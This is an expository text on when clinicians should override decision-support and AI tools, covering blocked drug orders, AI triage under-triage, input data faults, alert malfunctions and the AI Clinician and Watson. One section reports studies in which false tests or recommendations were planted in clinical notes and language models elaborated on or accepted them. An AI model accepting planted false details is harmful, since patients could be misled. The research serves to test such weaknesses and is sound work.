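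### The alert that blocked the order

The clearest evidence that a tool can delay treatment comes from a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. They tested an alert against prescribing the anticoagulant warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. According to *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), the trial randomised 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already standard practice. In the other group, the computer blocked the order.

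The alert was nearly a hard stop. A clinician could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, a reason clinicians gave for only seven alerts. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. That happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times a control-group clinician would have triggered one. The effect declined after the first three months, perhaps an early sign of alert fatigue.

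The hospitals' ethics board at first asked whether it was right to deny the alert to the control group. It later ended the trial early because monthly checks found that four patients in the alert group had gone without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and one critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

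The alerts in that group involved 52 patients, so the delays affected about 1 in 13 of them. This is too few patients for a reliable rate, and the trial did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The trial does show that "did not reorder within 10 minutes" is a poor measure of success, because it counts giving up on a necessary drug the same as avoiding a dangerous combination.

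The alert's wording may have contributed. It allowed an exception when the antibiotic was urgently needed but mentioned none for warfarin, the drug delayed in two of the four cases. The alert's designers presumably expected a phone call to be the only delay in an urgent case, but the delay, *T*, was one to three days for the three patients for whom it was recorded.

A clinician may override such an alert even when she agrees that the drugs interact. She may accept the risk of bleeding because the patient can't safely go without either drug, and plan extra blood tests to control that risk. If a different antibiotic would work as well, switching avoids the interaction without delaying treatment, so urgency doesn't justify an override.

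### Tools that assign too little urgency

Under-triage, which means giving a patient a lower urgency than their condition needs, may delay treatment even when the tool itself is fast. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that recommended a triage level within seconds to nurses in three American emergency departments, who were free to choose another. After its introduction, the share of patients placed in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median visit became 19 minutes shorter. This helps patients if the low-urgency labels are right, but each wrong one may make a sick patient wait longer.

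Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI offers directly to the public, under-triaged more than half of the emergencies in a test by the hospital's researchers. They used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The tool handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well, but in one asthma case it listed early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting.

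Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this headline figure comes from only four of the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of a diabetic emergency, with 33 errors in 64 responses. They could not test ChatGPT Health, so they gave the standard version of each case to six other models. On the same four cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time when they had to choose a letter under the original instructions, and 50% when they answered in free text. All the free-text errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which were scored as less urgent than going to the emergency department now.

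Fraile Navarro and colleagues see this as evidence that a test's format affects its result, and they are right that the 50% doesn't describe models telling people in danger to stay at home. But for someone with severe asthma, the difference between "today" and "now" may matter a great deal. No format was reliably safer. In a separate experiment on another asthma case, one model recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 answers where it had to pick a letter.

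A model's stated confidence does not help clinicians spot these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 psychiatric emergencies as less urgent than they were and reported high confidence each time. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all answers.

Studies of real patients suggest that the direction of error depends on the model. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) compared seven language models with emergency physicians on 39,375 visits to a Greek hospital. On average, the models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. But the instant version of GPT-5 recommended admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians had admitted. Even Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the seven at choosing a clinic, was poor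 at identifying patients for the shock room, where the most critical cases go. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

There is even less evidence about harm. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) looked for prospective studies with real primary care patients and found four, all of rule-based tools. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies defined it differently, and none assessed adverse events.

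### Why urgency doesn't favour the clinician's judgment

The main objection to overriding a tool to avoid delaying urgent treatment is that time pressure also makes clinicians less reliable. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, Taylor, Sangal and colleagues (2024) describe doctors who decide quickly on incomplete information, are constantly interrupted, and spend only about a minute per patient reading the chart. A doctor working under these conditions may skip the tool when she most needs it.

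Triage nurses can be less accurate than the software. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) measured the accuracy of nurses and two language models against paediatric specialists' assessments of 1,505 children at an Istanbul hospital.

| Assessor | Under-triaged | Over-triaged | Critically ill children recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
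| Nurses | 34.5% | 12.4% | 48 of 129 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 14.8% | 9.1% | 107 of 129 |
| Grok 3 | 16.6% | 36.3% | 126 of 129 |

The study left out children who came by ambulance and included none in the most urgent category, so it can't show whether nurses or the model would do better with a child close to death. But it is a strong argument against letting nurses lower a model's urgency rating just because the department is busy.

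Raising the rating is safer for that patient. If the Istanbul department had acted on whichever rating was more urgent, the nurse's or ChatGPT 4o's, it would have recognised at least 107 of the 129 critically ill children. It would also have over-triaged between 12.4% and 21.5% of all the children, and each child who moves up the queue makes others wait longer. A nurse therefore needs a specific reason, such as laboured breathing, to override a low-urgency label, even though over-triage is the less dangerous error.

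### Acting first and reviewing later

One reply to the objection is to let clinicians bypass a tool in an emergency and have someone check the decision afterwards. US blood banks already work this way. Federal rules let them release blood before compatibility testing is complete if a patient's life is in danger, but require a record of the justification and a physician's signature, which can come after the release. For AI triage, Amiot and Potier (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine*, call for structured override processes that let people intervene quickly, and report that some institutions have committees to review near misses.

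Reviewing the bypass may deter clinicians from calling every case urgent and can reveal a badly designed block, as the monthly checks did in Philadelphia. Reviewing the treatment itself helps the patient more directly. In intensive care, Qu and colleagues recommend taking cultures and starting broad antibiotics within the first hour if shock is likely, then using later results to narrow or stop treatment within 72 hours.

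A prompt review also changes the balance between treating now and waiting. Suppose the doctor gives the patient with a 10% chance of sepsis a first dose now and stops the drug if the tool's output is reassuring. If one dose does only 0.1 points of harm instead of 0.5, waiting prevents 0.90 × 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.07, points of expected harm but still causes 0.15. Treating first is now better, even though the patient probably doesn't have sepsis. This works only if someone stops the drug, so the doctor should set a time for the review when she writes the order.

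If a treatment causes immediate harm, later review cannot undo it. A stroke caused by bleeding can look the same at the bedside as one caused by a clot, and alteplase could make the bleeding fatal. Every minute counts, but doctors still scan the brain before giving the drug because the harm of treating the wrong patient outweighs the harm of waiting.

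## When the tool has been given wrong or missing data

A tool can process its data correctly and still fail a patient if some of those data are wrong. Suppose a blood result from the patient in the next bed ends up in the chart. The tool's output may be sound for someone with that result, but it doesn't apply to this patient, so it gives the doctor no reason either to follow the recommendation or to do the opposite. Until she corrects the result and runs the tool again, she doesn't know whether its recommendation for this patient would differ from her own judgment.

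When a doctor can tell that a tool has been given wrong or missing data, she has little reason to defer to it, even if its record is better than hers. Other grounds for an override may require her to weigh her judgment against that record. But bad data is often hard to recognize, because the most harmful wrong values tend to look ordinary.

### Kinds of input fault

| Fault | Example | What can reveal it |
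|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Another patient's blood count is in the chart | The name and date of birth on the original report |
| Wrong unit | A value in micromoles per litre goes into a field for milligrams per decilitre | The unit on the laboratory report |
| Stale result | On Thursday, a score still uses Monday's kidney test | The time of the sample |
| Missing value filled in as normal | Nobody has measured lactate, and the software assumes a normal level | A list of the values the software used |
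| Signal artefact | A loose sensor on a shivering patient gives a low oxygen reading | The waveform, or a reading from another finger |
| Copied-forward note | A doctor pastes in last month's note, which lists a drug the patient has since stopped | The patient, or the pharmacy |
| Transcription error | Someone types a weight of 97 kg as 79 kg | The scales |
| Measurement biased for one group | An oxygen sensor reads too high on dark skin | A different method of measurement |

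Rechecking the source will correct most of these errors. A missing value filled in as normal is harder to catch because the chart contains no wrong number to notice. Bias in an instrument is even harder to catch because a repeat measurement will have the same error.

### A unit error in a liver score

The MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) estimates how likely a patient with liver disease is to die within three months, and transplant services have used it to rank their waiting lists. The original formula is

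$$\text{MELD} = 3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin}) + 11.2\ln(\text{INR}) + 9.57\ln(\text{creatinine}) + 6.43$$

Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that a healthy liver clears, and the INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Bilirubin and creatinine must be in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The formula treats any value below 1.0 as 1.0 and any creatinine above 4.0 as 4.0.

A patient might have a bilirubin of 2.0, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL. Many countries report creatinine in micromoles per litre, where the same result is 88. If someone types 88 into the calculator, the cap reduces it to 4.0.

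| Term | Creatinine entered as 1.0 | Creatinine entered as 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| INR | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Creatinine | 0 | 13.27 |
| Constant | 6.43 | 6.43 |
| Score | 13.59, rounded to 14 | 26.86, rounded to 27 |

A score of 27 is plausible and could move this patient ahead of people who are much sicker. The cap is meant to stop kidney failure from dominating the score, but here it also hides the mistake. Without the cap, the score would have been about 56, and anyone would have noticed because the scale ends at 40.

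A missing value can do the opposite. Suppose another patient has the same bilirubin and INR but a creatinine of 3.0, so the correct score is 24. If the creatinine result hasn't arrived and the software fills in 1.0, the score is 14, and the patient loses priority.

Language models can make a unit error even when the chart is right. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which sorts models' mistakes in clinical calculations, has a category for values used without the necessary conversion.

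### Correcting the data and running the tool again

A data error invalidates a tool's output only if it is large enough to change what the tool recommends. If someone had typed the first patient's bilirubin as 2.2 instead of 2.0, the score would still have been 14. The simplest way to find out whether an error matters is to run the tool again with the right value.

When the right value isn't known yet, the doctor can run the tool with the lowest and highest plausible values. With the creatinine unknown, the first patient's score lies between 14 and 27. If both scores lead to the same decision, the doctor can go ahead. If they don't, the patient needs the blood test, but in an emergency the doctor has to decide without the score.

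The clinician who sees a false alert also isn't always in a position to correct the record. For example, the computer may warn of an interaction with a drug that the patient says he has stopped taking but that is still on his medication list. Sittig, in Kusterbeck, recommends cleaning up the list but concedes that this may be unrealistic in an emergency department, where other doctors may have ordered the drugs and may still be managing them. An emergency doctor can reasonably override the alert and tell whoever manages the drug that the patient reports having stopped it. If she only overrides the alert, the next clinician will get the same false warning.

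Once the data are right, a doctor who still rejects the tool's output needs a reason other than the old error.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Running the tool again doesn't help if the new measurement has the same fault as the old one. Many early-warning scores use readings from a pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen saturation by shining light through a finger. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples, the reference method, in about 10,000 patients. They looked for occult hypoxaemia, in which the true saturation was below 88% although the oximeter showed more than 92%. Black patients were two to three times as likely as white patients to have it, according to the summary in *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters*.

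*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices, objects that Sjoding and colleagues pooled several manufacturers' oximeters, so their result may not apply to any particular model. Martin and colleagues partly addressed this in a British study published in *The BMJ* in January 2026. They tested five fingertip models separately on 903 critically ill adults, and measured skin tone instead of relying on recorded race. All five gave higher readings on darker skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on average, as HealthDay's *Higher Peripheral Oxygen Saturation Measures Seen With Darker Skin Tone* (2026) reports. However, the health service had given these models to patients for use at home, so the result may not apply to hospital monitors.

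Even a difference of 1.5 points had a large effect on missed cases. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. The effect is large because the cutoffs are only 2 points apart. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and an oximeter's readings have a standard deviation of 2 points. An unbiased oximeter would show more than 94% about 16% of the time, while one that reads 1.5 points too high would do so about 40% of the time.

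Because the bias runs in a known direction, a doctor should doubt reassuring outputs more than alarming ones. In the BMJ study, false alarms became less common as skin tone darkened. If a dark-skinned patient is breathless and a score based partly on oximetry gives a low risk, taking an arterial blood sample is better than taking another reading from the same clip. Subtracting a fixed amount won't reliably correct the readings, because they also vary more in Black patients. A study of American veterans, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, found that even after a reading had closely matched a blood sample, a later normal reading was less reassuring in a Black patient than in a white one.

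The error can change a diagnosis as well as a single reading. Sleep studies often grade sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow, partly by counting drops in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study in which oxygen-based scoring detected roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. If a person had 18 events an hour and the scoring missed a fifth of them, the count would be about 14, below the usual cutoff of 15 for moderate disease.

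It is less clear how much harm results. Thomas Valley, a lung specialist who co-wrote an editorial on the BMJ study, warns in HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026) that a falsely normal reading might lead an ambulance crew to leave someone at home. But the systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* found too little evidence for firm conclusions about disparities in clinical impact. Patients with occult hypoxaemia do worse, though they may also be sicker to begin with.

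Regulation has moved slowly. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a nonbinding draft, recommends how manufacturers should test for the effect of skin pigmentation. It raises the recommended number of study participants to at least 150 but doesn't cover general wellness oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies, according to MedTech Dive. Some newer sensors may be better. Philips (2026) claims that one of its sensors, which the FDA cleared in July, differs in accuracy by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin. But a clinician can rarely tell from a reading in the chart which sensor produced it.

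### When the chart is right but the tool misreads it

A doctor may check the chart, find every value correct, and still get bad advice, because the fault can lie between the chart and the tool. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an investigation of four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The researchers used each alert's normal pattern to estimate how often it should have fired.

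| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule | 9,774 missing alerts | Over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, and left them blank | 176,708 missing alerts | 850 days |
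| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade made them fire for the wrong patients | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | After a server restart, a drug classification service listed no drugs of this type | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

(One patient can set off the same alert many times, so far fewer patients were affected than these numbers suggest.)

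In the amiodarone and aspirin failures, the rules were sound but received the wrong drug information. In the other two failures, the rule or the software around it had changed. The difference matters to whoever repairs the tool, but a clinician can't fix either kind of failure by correcting the chart.

Clinicians noticed the extra alerts quickly. During the upgrade failure, alerts recommended a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. The missing alerts were far harder to spot. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code, and the alert wasn't due until a patient had taken the drug for a year, so for the first year nothing seemed wrong. The fault was discovered only because Wright happened to use that alert in a demonstration. A clinician can't override an alert that never appears, and the absence of an alert is weak evidence that the patient needs nothing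 done.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 hospital informatics chiefs, who were not a representative sample. All but two had seen at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from user reports, while only six had found any by reviewing reports on how their tools performed. At the Boston hospital, users often knew about a fault when safety leaders and software developers did not. Clinicians who dismiss a nonsensical alert without reporting it protect their own patient but leave the fault in place for other patients.

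Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, so the problems were not limited to the Boston hospital and the record system it had built itself. Sittig's example of the drug applied to the skin is also part of a wider problem. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions that arose from how hospitals had coded the way patients take a drug. Some caused false alerts and others suppressed alerts that should have fired.

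### False details planted in cases for language models

Language models take in free text, so any false statement in a note can become an input. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to such statements in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*. They wrote 300 short cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, sign or disease. One was a blood test called "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*. Six models answered every case under three conditions, producing 5,400 outputs. The researchers counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

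| Models | Failures without a warning | Failures with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, in a later test | 65% | 7.67% |

The GPT-5 figures come from *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning, but a warning helped GPT-5 much more. Setting the models' temperature to zero did not significantly improve their results.

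Real charts rarely contain invented blood tests. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classifies the 2025 experiment as intentional misrepresentation that doesn't mimic real-world input. Models might also handle a wrong creatinine better or worse than a test that doesn't exist. A model could in principle recognise a made-up test name as unfamiliar, while a creatinine of 4.0 in the wrong patient's chart looks like an ordinary entry.

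A 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* came closer to a faulty chart. The researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and added one false recommendation to each. In one example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of the clinical notes, but accepted only 8.9% of false claims from the website Reddit, according to Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*. Attributing a claim to a senior clinician made models more likely to accept it. (Dennstädt puts the number of models at 20, as does *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, but Mount Sinai's press release gives nine.)

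This pattern is bad for copied-forward notes, which are clinical records and read like them. Models varied widely, though, with GPT-4o accepting only 10.6% of the false statements overall and some small models accepting more than 60%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the exact rates are dated. The safer inference is that a model's fluent summary of a note doesn't confirm anything in the note.

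### Automatic checks

Software could catch many input errors before they reach the tool. A range check rejects values that are almost impossible in a living patient, such as a creatinine of 88 mg/dL. A MELD calculator with this check would prompt the user for the unit instead of applying the cap without warning. But a range check can't detect an INR of 5.1 typed in place of 1.5, because patients on warfarin can have an INR that high. In the liver patient, that error would also produce a score of 27.

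A change check compares each result with the patient's previous one, so it would catch the jump from 1.5 to 5.1. It would also flag real changes, which are most common in patients who are getting worse. Suppose 1 in 1,000 results is wrong, and a check flags 80% of the wrong results and 1% of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 results, it would flag 80 wrong ones and 999 correct ones. Only about 7% of its warnings would point to an actual error, and staff would soon learn to click through them.

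Language models may find errors that simple rules miss, but they also raise false alarms. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with an error inserted. A model that flags every note catches all the errors but also flags every correct note. When models flagged both notes in a pair, they had usually located the sentence containing the error in the faulty one.

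Checks work better when they can read the original record. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted errors into 416 logs of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks and asked six models to find them. The models and a rule-based checker that could read the full health record together detected 97% of the errors. The benchmark's original grader had accepted all 38 cases in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check. However, these errors were in the agents' actions rather than the patients' data. If the record itself is wrong, a checker that relies on it will approve an action that matches the wrong value.

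The same limit applies to filters on a tool's output. The system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* rejects any generated text containing a number that doesn't appear in the input. This blocks invented creatinine values, but it would accept 88 because that number is in the input.

### "Bad data" as an excuse

Most long medical records contain some mistake, so a clinician who dislikes a recommendation can usually find one. In the 100 invented cases, the tool was right in 18 of the 26 disagreements. Suppose a third of all charts contain a harmless error, whether the tool or the doctor is right. A doctor who overrides the tool whenever she finds one will correct about 3 of its 8 wrong recommendations but also override 6 of its 18 correct ones. She will be right in about 87 cases, compared with 90 if she had always deferred.

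Running the tool again guards against this, because the doctor has to identify the wrong value, find the right one and accept that the recommendation may not change. If it doesn't, the error was not a reason to reject the recommendation.

Even honest corrections can mislead if a doctor makes them selectively. For example, a doctor who is reluctant to refer patients for transplant might check the inputs only when the MELD score is high. She will then correct falsely high scores but leave falsely low ones alone. If creatinine errors are as likely to be too high as too low, her patients' scores will be too low on average, even though each correction is right, and some who need a transplant will not get one.

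One Istanbul nurse interviewed by Sengul and colleagues avoids this problem by checking everything, but few wards have the staff for that. A more practical rule is to decide, before seeing the output, which inputs to verify. For MELD, that could mean confirming the creatinine's unit and date for every patient, whatever the score.

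## When the tool departs from a guideline without giving a reason

Even with correct data, a tool may recommend something that the relevant guideline doesn't. A guideline sets out what a panel of experts recommends for a typical patient with a given condition. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that standard treatment for septic shock, dangerously low blood pressure caused by an infection, has historically begun with intravenous fluid, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight. If that fails, doctors add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Suppose a tool recommends a vasopressor after very little fluid and gives no reason. The recommendation may be a mistake, or it may reflect a pattern in data from thousands of earlier patients that people like this one do badly with more fluid.

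When the tool follows the guideline and the clinician wants to do something else, the guideline is the reason for the tool's recommendation. The clinician then has to justify the departure, for example by pointing to a contraindication that the tool did not account for. But when the tool departs from the guideline, an override returns the patient to standard care. That is easy to defend, so clinicians may override by reflex and discard good advice along with bad.

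### Judging a departure in steps

1. Find out how strong the guideline's evidence is. In a 2019 review in *JAMA*, Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues found that only 8.5% of 2,930 recommendations in American cardiology guidelines rested on several randomised trials. A tool that contradicts one of those is probably wrong. If the recommendation rests on expert opinion, the contradiction is much weaker evidence of a mistake.

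2. Check whether the guideline covers this patient. The trials behind it may have excluded people with kidney failure or several illnesses at once. For such a patient the tool may be filling a gap in the guideline, although its developers may have had few similar patients too.

3. Look for newer evidence. A guideline can be years out of date, but so can a tool. The developers of the sepsis tool described below used hospital admissions from 2001 to 2012.

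4. Consider how much harm the action could do and whether anyone can undo it. A nurse can turn down a vasopressor within minutes, but nobody can take back a dose of chemotherapy. Intensive-care doctors in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* often dealt with uncertainty by giving a small amount of fluid and watching what happened. One told the researchers that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". A doctor can try out a reversible departure in the same way.

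5. Find out how the tool has done when it departed from guidelines before. Its overall accuracy doesn't answer this.

A tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable it is when it departs from a guideline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool advises on 1,000 patients. It follows the guideline for 900 of them and is right about 890. It departs from the guideline for the other 100, and its advice is better than the guideline's for 60 of them and worse for 40. The tool is right for 95% of all patients but wrong in 40% of its departures.

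Whether to follow those departures depends on the stakes, as with the treatment threshold. If a right departure does as much good as a wrong one does harm, more than 50% of them must be right, so the tool's 60% is enough. If a wrong departure does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 67%, and the doctor should keep to the guideline. The first three steps adjust the chance that the departure is right for this patient, and the fourth adjusts the threshold. When nobody knows the tool's record in similar departures, the doctor has only those adjustments to go on and should usually follow a strong guideline that covers the patient.

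### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to improve on standard sepsis treatment is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties which sequence of actions works best. The software couldn't experiment on patients, so it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston.

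The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's care into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, including vital signs and blood tests. They grouped similar blocks into 750 patient states. They allowed 25 treatment options, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. They assigned a reward to each patient's record if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not. The software used these records to estimate $Q(s, a)$, the expected final reward from giving treatment *a* in state *s* and choosing the best options from then on. It recommends the treatment with the highest *Q*.

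The researchers then tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% if doctors had followed its recommendations. On a scale from −100 to 100, the estimated value of its recommendations was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

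The mortality finding could arise even if the dose made no difference. Suppose that, whatever the dose, 10% of 800 stable patients die and 40% of 200 failing patients die. The tool recommends a moderate dose for everyone. Doctors treat failing patients more aggressively, so they give the moderate dose to 90% of the stable patients but only 20% of the failing ones.

| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
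|---|---|---|---|
| Dose matched the tool's advice | 720 + 40 = 760 | 72 + 16 = 88 | 12% |
| Dose differed from it | 80 + 160 = 240 | 8 + 64 = 72 | 30% |

The estimated value of 84.5 is better evidence, because it compares treatments given to patients in the same recorded state. It comes from a method called weighted importance sampling, which gives each past patient a weight:

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{P(\text{tool chooses the treatment given in block } t)}{P(\text{doctors choose the treatment given in block } t)}$$

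When a tool is evaluated on past records, patients whose doctors happened to do what the tool would have done count heavily, while the rest count for little or nothing. Few patients match all the way through. If doctors agreed with the tool 70% of the time in each of 18 blocks, independently, only 0.7<sup>18</sup> of patients, or fewer than 2 in 1,000, would match in every block. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative, the effective sample size was 3 out of 2,531 patients in one group and 8 out of 274 in another. The more unconventional a tool's advice is, the fewer past patients were treated that way, and the less evidence their records provide.

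Records also leave out some of the reasons for treatment. A doctor may hold back fluid because the patient looks swollen, and never write that down. The method assumes that no unrecorded reason affects both treatment and outcome. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says this assumption is rarely true and recommends treating most outputs of these models as hypotheses. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called for clinical trials, and acknowledged that the AI Clinician had some laboratory results earlier than doctors would have.

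### What later work found

Jeter (2019) soon criticized the original paper in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, critics said the early models recommended nonsensical actions and under-treated the sickest patients. The techniques have since improved, but as of April 2026 no hospital had put a sepsis treatment recommender into practice.

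CLOVERS, an American trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2023, roughly tested the AI Clinician's general tendency to recommend less fluid and earlier vasopressors. It randomised 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to that approach or to more fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before discharge home, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The departure therefore looks defensible as a general policy, but no better than giving more fluid. The trial didn't test the AI Clinician's main intended benefit, which was choosing the right balance for each patient.

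In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) examined how well another sepsis model performed for different kinds of patient. The model searched past records for similar patients and recommended whichever of 12 treatment plans had the lowest predicted mortality. On 6,928 patients whose records were not used to develop it, its advice scored 2.97 points better than the doctors' decisions, under much the same scoring method as in the 2018 study.

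| Patients | Tool's score minus doctors' score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Viable treatments varied widely | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Abnormal results in several organ systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Most severely ill | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

The two negative results don't prove that the tool was worse than doctors, because both intervals include zero. But in both groups, its advantage was significantly smaller than among other patients. These are complex cases, where guidelines help least and clinicians most want advice. A doctor who trusted the tool's departures from guidelines in these cases because of its overall score would be relying on evidence from easier cases.

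The same researchers gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose a plan that an expert panel rated as optimal in 56.3% of decisions. They would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Unaided physicians chose an optimal plan in 47.1% of decisions, which was not significantly different from the rate with a recommendation. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who did well had often chosen a plan one step away from it, with slightly different doses. An unexplained departure can therefore be a useful prompt to think again, even for a doctor who ends up modifying the recommendation.

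### Watson for Oncology

The AI Clinician's advice was unconventional but arguable, whereas some of Watson for Oncology's advice was plainly unsafe. IBM trained Watson to recommend cancer treatments with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In July 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that listed several unsafe recommendations. In one, Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man who had lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warned against using it in patients like him.

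Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it believed Watson's recommendation came from testing the system and that no real patient had received it, so the case is evidence of a dangerous fault but not of harm. A doctor would not have needed Watson's reasons to reject the advice, because the warning on the drug's label was specific and covered this patient, and a fatal bleed is irreversible.

Evidence from treated patients looks very different, but it addresses another question. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) compared Watson with the tumour board of a hospital in Bengaluru, India, on 638 breast cancers. It reported 93% agreement, counting cases in which Watson listed the board's choice only as worth considering. The board also reconsidered the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, in light of newer treatments, but did not re-examine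 those where they had agreed, so this review could raise the figure but not lower it.

Agreement with a tumour board shows that a tool is conventional. The study measured agreement but did not compare survival, so it can't show whether the 7% of patients on whom Watson and the board disagreed, about 45 people, would have done better on Watson's advice or the board's. It therefore gives doctors no evidence that they can rely on Watson when it departs from the board.

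### The mysterious oracle

Developers build tools like the AI Clinician to improve on current practice, so some of the tools' advice has to look odd. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, call the result a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the tool's advice leads to better outcomes on average but is sometimes worse, and doctors get no context to help them tell when. Festor and colleagues want doctors to use critical thinking to distinguish novel but superior advice from harmful advice.

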